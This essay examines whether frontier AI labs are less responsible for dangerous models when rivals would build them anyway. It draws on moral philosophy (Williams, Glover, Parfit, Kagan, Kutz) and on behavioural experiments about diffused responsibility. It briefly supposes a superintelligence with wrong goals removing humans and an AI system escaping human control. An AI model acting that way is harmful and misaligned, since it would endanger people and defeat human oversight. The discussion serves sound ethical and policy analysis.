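In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers can't choose a modern AI's goals precisely, because they grow it through training rather than design it piece by piece. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could remove humans who were in its way, and nobody would get a second attempt. If they are right, even a careful lab can't build superintelligence safely with anything like today's methods, so it makes no difference which lab gets there first. They want an international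 ban on building superintelligence.

Amodei replies that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but success with a model that people can still correct is limited evidence about a model they can't correct.

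A defender of Anthropic can also accept the pessimists' view and still doubt that the company should stop alone. Every lab puts everyone at risk, so if Anthropic stops, OpenAI will still endanger the same people. In Gan's model, a lab that nearly stops removes its own share of the danger. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that any superintelligence would be fatal, removing one of several builders would only delay the danger, and probably not by much, because the lags between labs are now short. The greater benefit would have to come from the second half of SURA, the effect on governments and the public of seeing a leading lab give up its business because it thought its product too dangerous.

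A lab can send that signal only once, and afterward it would have less influence over how its rivals build. Carlsmith thinks the time may come for Anthropic to drop out and focus on advocacy or on safety research that anyone can use. He wishes he were more confident that the company would do so if that time came.

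## If someone else would do it, is the builder less responsible?

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that refusing won't make the job or the laboratory go away. He also knows that if George turns it down, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

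The philosopher Bernard Williams made up this case for *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), his debate with J. J. C. Smart about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly, but Williams thought that was the wrong answer.

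In George's case the replacement claim is true because Williams wrote it into the story. A real lab can't be so sure, but for the leading American labs in late 2026 the claim is strong enough that its moral consequences matter. If a rival would have built the same model at the same time, a lab's decision to build may leave the world no worse off, but it doesn't follow that the lab is less responsible for its own model.

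### Making no difference and making things less bad

The older chemist gives George two arguments. The first is that somebody will do the research anyway, so taking the job makes no difference. If that is right, it removes an objection to the job but leaves the salary as the only reason to take it. The second is that George would do the research more slowly than his rival, so taking the job makes things less bad. That is a positive reason, but it needs more evidence. George has to know how the rival would behave, and he has to be right that he will still be working slowly after five years of deadlines and promotions. The careful-builder claim is an argument of this second kind.

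Politicians combine the two arguments as well. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) describes an October 2016 British debate on suspending arms sales to Saudi Arabia, after allegations that its forces had used British weapons for war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, said that other Western countries would quickly take Britain's place "with nothing like the same compunctions". Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide the energy company Enron's losses, made only the first argument and then rejected it. He said that if he had refused, the company would "have just found another CFO", but he compared that excuse to defending a murder by saying that somebody else would have committed it.

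Sometimes, though, it clearly matters whether someone else would step in. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them by standing on a platform, which raises a lift. You could be the fourth, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself, in which case a fifth person would take your place on the platform. You should save the ten, because the miners would be rescued without you.

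The miners example also shows that being replaceable reduces credit as well as blame. If a rival's model would have led to the same medical discovery a week later, a lab can't count that discovery as a benefit of its decision to build. A lab that argues the harm would have happened anyway has to accept that most of the benefits would have too.

You are responsible for what you do even if someone else would have done it. Suppose you steal an unlocked bicycle ten minutes before another thief would have taken it. The owner would have lost it either way, but you still have to give it back. Likewise, a lab whose model helps someone carry out an attack has to answer for that model, even if a rival's model would have helped just as much.

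### Harm that people do together

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, thinks most of us would not take this excuse very seriously in cases like weapons research. But he finds it very hard to refute, especially for somebody who believes that moral decisions should depend mainly on their consequences.

Glover begins with a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's meal. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one. The bandits leave with all the food, believing they have done no harm. Glover answers that if it takes a hundred acts to cause a noticeable harm of this sort, each act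 causes a hundredth of it.

Dividing the harm among those who cause it doesn't answer the excuse that someone else would do it, because a bandit who stays at home saves no beans if another takes his place. For those cases Glover looks at side effects. One person's refusal may encourage a second person to refuse, and then a third, which he calls a spiral. He adds that acts of moral independence help to create "a climate where social pressures are less". A leading lab's refusal would have far larger side effects than one young chemist's, since governments, employees and rivals would all notice. Häggström hopes for such effects when he asks a lab to shut down its frontier work and say why.

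Fairness may matter too. Glover contrasts a person who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others push harder, with a person who doesn't bother to vote, which adds no burden to other voters. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, objects that failing to do your part can be unfair even when it burdens nobody. A lab that raced while its rivals kept to a slower pace would be open to this objection even if its model proved harmless.

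Parfit's best-known answer uses a case in which X and Y shoot the same person at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed. Neither shooter made a difference, since the victim would have died anyway. If an act were wrong only when it made a difference, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. The people responsible are the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

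If two rival labs' models caused a disaster that either lab's model would have caused alone, both labs would belong to the group that, on Parfit's account, together caused the harm. Neither could excuse itself by saying that the other would have caused the disaster anyway.

This explains why the group has done wrong, but it gives less guidance to a member who can't influence the rest. If Y will shoot regardless of what X does, X can't save the victim by not shooting. Most people would still say X mustn't shoot, and their reason can't be the number of deaths, because that is the same either way.

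### A small chance of a large harm

Kagan (2011) considers cases in which the result is bad if enough people do something, although no individual seems to make any difference. He responds by looking at the chance that one person's act does make a difference. Suppose a butcher buys chickens in crates of 25 and orders another crate whenever 25 have been sold. Most customers change nothing by buying a chicken, but one in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more. Customers who don't know their place in the sequence have a one-in-25 chance of causing 25 deaths, which averages out to one death per purchase. The excuse that a single purchase makes no difference is therefore a bad one, even though it is usually true.

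Kagan believes all such cases work this way. Parfit described a thousand torturers who each turn a dial so slightly that the victim can't feel the change, although together the turns cause agony. Kagan thinks at least one of those turns must make a difference the victim can feel.

Julia Nefsky denied this in a reply published the same year. If you asked the victim about the pain after every turn, the answer would have to change at some point, but the pain needn't have become noticeably worse at that turn. Perhaps no single turn of the dial changes discomfort into agony, just as no single grain of sand changes a few grains into a heap. If so, there is no trigger, so nobody can calculate the chance of setting it off.

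Kagan's method fits a catastrophe fairly well. An AI system either escapes human control or it doesn't, and each lab's project adds to the chance that one will, as in Gan's model. Nefsky's objection matters more for gradual harms, such as people losing the habit of thinking for themselves, where no single AI model makes a noticeable difference.

Kagan's reasoning can also support a lab's case. A customer who sees the butcher opening a fresh crate knows that one more purchase probably won't trigger an order. Similarly, if five companies have already published models that can help a terrorist make a weapon, a sixth such model is unlikely to be the one that makes an attack possible.

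### Integrity and complicity

Williams argues that arguments about outcomes, however refined, leave out the importance of who does what. Under utilitarianism, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which he calls negative responsibility. By that standard, if George turns down the job, he is responsible for the extra weapons research that the keener chemist does in his place. Williams replies that the research would be the other man's doing, and that it matters to George which acts are his own. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. Williams thinks it attacks George's integrity to tell him to set that opposition aside whenever someone else's plans mean it would lead to a worse outcome.

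Williams thought integrity can be outweighed. In a companion case, a traveler named Jim meets a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain offers to release nineteen if Jim shoots the other one himself. Williams thought Jim probably should accept, but he objected to a theory that makes the answer look easy.

A lab's position is more like George's than Jim's. Jim can see the people he would save, whereas a careful lab has to estimate the good it does by forecasting what its rivals would do without it. But integrity can also count in favor of building. If a founder's deepest commitment is to make AI less dangerous, and they sincerely believe that building does so, stepping aside would betray that commitment.

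Glover discusses integrity as the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian writer's resolve that even if lies came to rule the world, they would not do so through him. An obvious objection is that someone who follows this principle keeps a clean record while other people suffer for it. If George's refusal means that a more dangerous weapon exists a year earlier, the fact that he had no part in it does little for its victims.

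Complicity is another reason to refuse. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who knowingly take part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does, however little each adds. One of his examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden, which involved so many aircraft that no single crew made a difference to the destruction.

Competing labs don't have a joint project, so Kutz's principle applies mostly to the people inside each one. An engineer who knowingly helps train a dangerous model shares responsibility for it, even if the company could easily have hired somebody just as good. Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos did nothing to stop the atomic bomb, but on this view he was right to care whether he kept helping to build it.

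### When every lab reasons the same way

Suppose each of three labs builds frontier models only because it correctly predicts that the other two will. Each lab's excuse is then true, but only because the other labs rely on it too.

Falk and his co-authors model this problem mathematically. Eight people each decide whether to take €10, and if even one takes it, something bad happens. The pleasure of €10 counts as 1, and c is how much a person minds the bad outcome on the same scale. The chance that the other seven all refuse is p, which is also the chance that this person's choice decides the outcome.

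Someone who takes the money gets 1 − c. Someone who refuses gets no money and suffers the bad outcome only if another person takes it, so their expected result is −(1 − p)c. Taking the money is at least as good when

1 − c ≥ −(1 − p)c, which simplifies to c ≤ 1/p.

A person who decides alone has p = 1 and refuses if c is more than 1. If each of the seven others has a 90 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.9 to the seventh power, or 48 percent, so the cutoff rises to 2.1. People who mind the outcome twice as much as they would enjoy the money now take it. If their change of mind lowers everyone's chance of refusing to 70 percent, p falls to 8 percent and the cutoff rises to 12. Eventually almost everyone who reasons by consequences takes the money, including people who hate the result.

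The excuse would fail if enough people refused regardless of what they expected the others to do, as Kantians might. Otherwise, the group needs some way to make each person's decision depend on the others' decisions. The people in the example can only guess what the other seven will do, but labs can watch each other or ask for a common rule.

### Mice, money and groups of eight

Falk and colleagues tested this with real consequences. Their main experiment offered 252 people, mostly students in Bonn, a choice between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life. The participants first watched a video of gas killing mice. Then 124 of them decided alone, each about one mouse. The other 128 decided in groups of eight without seeing each other's choices, and eight mice died if at least one member took the money.

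Among those who decided alone, 46 percent took the money. In the groups, 59 percent did. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time, so on its own it is only moderate evidence. The totals were much further apart, because one person was enough to condemn a whole group's mice. The individuals killed 57 of their 124 mice, and the groups killed all 128 of theirs. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would have died without the experiment, as the participants learned afterward.)

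A second experiment had the same form but replaced the mouse with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the 121 people who decided alone, 40 percent kept €10 for themselves instead of giving to the charity. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice canceled everybody's donation, 58 percent kept the money, and none of the 15 groups gave to the charity.

| Charity experiment | Kept the money, first round | Change in the second round |
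|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 40% | Less than 1 point |
| Groups of eight, deciding at the same time | 58% | Up 12.5 points |
| Groups of eight, deciding in turn | 72% | Up 14 points |

The groups whose members decided in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones had done, are the closest to the history of AI. Of those who went first, 43 percent kept the money, about the same as people who decided alone. But once somebody had canceled the donation, 145 of the 153 people who came later kept the money too. A lab that builds first gives the labs that follow it a true excuse that it can't use itself. In the second round, after most groups had lost their donations, 77 percent of those who went first kept the money.

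People were also less likely to take the money when they thought their own choice was more likely to decide the outcome. Most people overestimated that chance, so with more accurate beliefs they would probably have behaved more selfishly. But in both experiments, about 18 percent of the group members who thought they had no chance of affecting the outcome still refused the money.

Falk and his co-authors use these choices to estimate what the groups lost by their own standards. They value the average participant's distress over the death of eight mice at about €71, and nobody earned more than €10 from it. On average, group members ended up the equivalent of €65 worse off than if everyone had refused and the mice had lived. The figures depend on assumptions about how moral feelings vary among people, but it is hard to dispute that the groups ended up worse off.

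### Does it help if people agree that the act is wrong?

A clear social norm may weaken the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran a series of experiments on whether people use this excuse to justify selfish acts. They conclude that their data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear social norm limits the excuse's influence. In their 2017 working paper of the same name, they had made the stronger claim that people don't use the excuse when a norm condemns the act.

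If the cautious version is right, the excuse can apply widely in AI, because no such norm exists there. Some people think building frontier models is reckless, while others admire it and invest in the companies that do it.

Another experiment suggests that disapproval may not be enough. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman set up markets with five buyers and five sellers. Every trade earned the two traders some money and canceled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The early trades were profitable, but the last few left the buyer and seller only 20 cents to share.

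In one kind of market, each person could make at most three of the 15 possible trades, so anyone who stopped trading reduced the total damage. The other had no such limit, so if one person stopped, another could make the trade instead. Traders completed 78 percent of the possible trades in the first kind of market and 99 percent in the second. For the 20-cent trades, 32 percent of people in the limited market tried to take part, compared with 83 percent in the unlimited one.

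Most of these people were not unusually callous. Ziegler and colleagues had measured beforehand how much each person cared about the donations. Even among the half who cared more, 72 percent tried to make the least profitable trades in the unlimited market. Participants generally rated canceling a donation for €1 as somewhat inappropriate, and the ratings were about the same after both kinds of market, so these people went against a standard they still accepted.

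A later set of sessions tested whether beliefs about other people caused this behavior. Before a late trade, 200 participants saw figures from either a busy or a quiet earlier session. Those who saw the busy session expected about seven of the other nine traders to take part, and those who saw the quiet one expected between three and four. Among the traders who had to move first, 70 percent of those shown the busy session tried to trade, compared with 44 percent of those shown the quiet one. Convincing people that others were holding back made many of them hold back too. This is some support for letting rival labs see what the others are doing, as long as they see restraint.

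Besides competition, making the same choice repeatedly may weaken people's scruples. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found that repetition explained an earlier result that had been attributed to markets. Ziegler and his co-authors largely avoid this problem because their two kinds of market ran for the same number of rounds. Repetition could still matter for labs, which decide again whether to build with each generation of models.

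### How observers judge people who are easy to replace

People also apply this reasoning to others. In *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) told participants about a village where a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor had built a ship. The ship needed all three workers, but the village might have had three spare carpenters and only one spare tailor. Participants rated how responsible each worker was for the ship, from 0 to 100. Each of the three experiments had 100 participants.

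Observers rated workers as less responsible when there were more possible replacements. The ratings depended on the chance that at least one replacement would have been available, which is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if there are n replacements and each is available with probability p. If p is 75 percent, one replacement makes the chance 75 percent, two make it 94 percent and three make it 98 percent. The first replacement therefore matters most, and a lab with one capable rival would already get most of any reduction in responsibility that observers allow.

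Participants judged replaceable workers only modestly less responsible. In the first experiment, the formula that best fits the ratings gives 88 points to a worker nobody could have replaced and about 60 to one who would certainly have been replaced. In the second, a worker scored about 70 when all four possible replacements were busy and 63 when all four were free. Some participants did not lower their ratings for replaceability because they thought all three workers had done equally necessary work.

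These ratings are about causing something good, so they are only indirect evidence about blame. Participants judged the gears of a machine much as they judged the villagers, which suggests they were thinking more about causes than morals. Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to follow the same pattern but did not test it. If it does, the public will blame a lab somewhat less if a rival was close behind it, but will still hold it mostly responsible.

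### What students can tell us about chief executives

The experiments show that many ordinary people act on this excuse and that their beliefs about others affect what they do. They also show that people can go ahead with an act they still think is improper. Company leaders are probably susceptible to the excuse too, but their situation differs from the participants' in ways that could make them more or less inclined to use it.

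The head of a lab who goes ahead isn't necessarily making the selfish choice that these experiments measure. A student in Bonn who took €10 did some harm and benefited nobody else. The head of a lab may earn a fortune, but may also sincerely expect the model to cure diseases, and the harm is uncertain. The students also chose anonymously and couldn't negotiate with each other, whereas the heads of labs are publicly known and can negotiate.

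The experiments also did not test the argument that labs care about most, that they would do the work more carefully than whoever would replace them. The mouse died whoever took the money, so no participant could claim to be killing it more carefully than the next person would. The results therefore apply to George's first argument but not his second. The racing experiment described earlier has a similar gap, because its players could not make the whole race safer by taking part.

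Experiments of this kind can't show that the excuse is a bad one, either. Whether an argument is sound doesn't depend on how many people accept it or whether they profit from accepting it. In the charity groups whose members decided at the same time, at least two people in every group kept the money, so everyone who told themselves that somebody else would do it was right, even though each had a €10 incentive to believe it.

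Having a motive to believe something is still a good reason to check the belief. In a preregistered study of the same excuse among consumers, Danzer and Holzmann found that it affected people's beliefs about how common selfish behavior was and how acceptable others found it. Falk and his co-authors found no such bias when they asked 87 uninvolved observers to guess how the groups would behave, since the observers' guesses were about the same as the participants' own. Whether people adopt beliefs because they are convenient seems to depend on the setting, and the temptation is stronger for a builder with billions of dollars at stake than for a participant with €10 at stake.

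Critics of the labs need the same check, because someone who wants a lab to close has a motive to believe nobody would replace it.
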